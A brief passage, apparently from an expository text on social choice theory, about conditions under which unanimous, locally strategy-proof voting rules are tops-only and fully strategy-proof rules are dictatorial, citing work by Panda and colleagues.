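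The two conditions are also sufficient if every unanimous, locally strategy-proof rule on the domain is tops-only. Panda and colleagues leave open whether the two conditions guarantee that every such rule is tops-only, but they prove that under these conditions every unanimous, fully strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.
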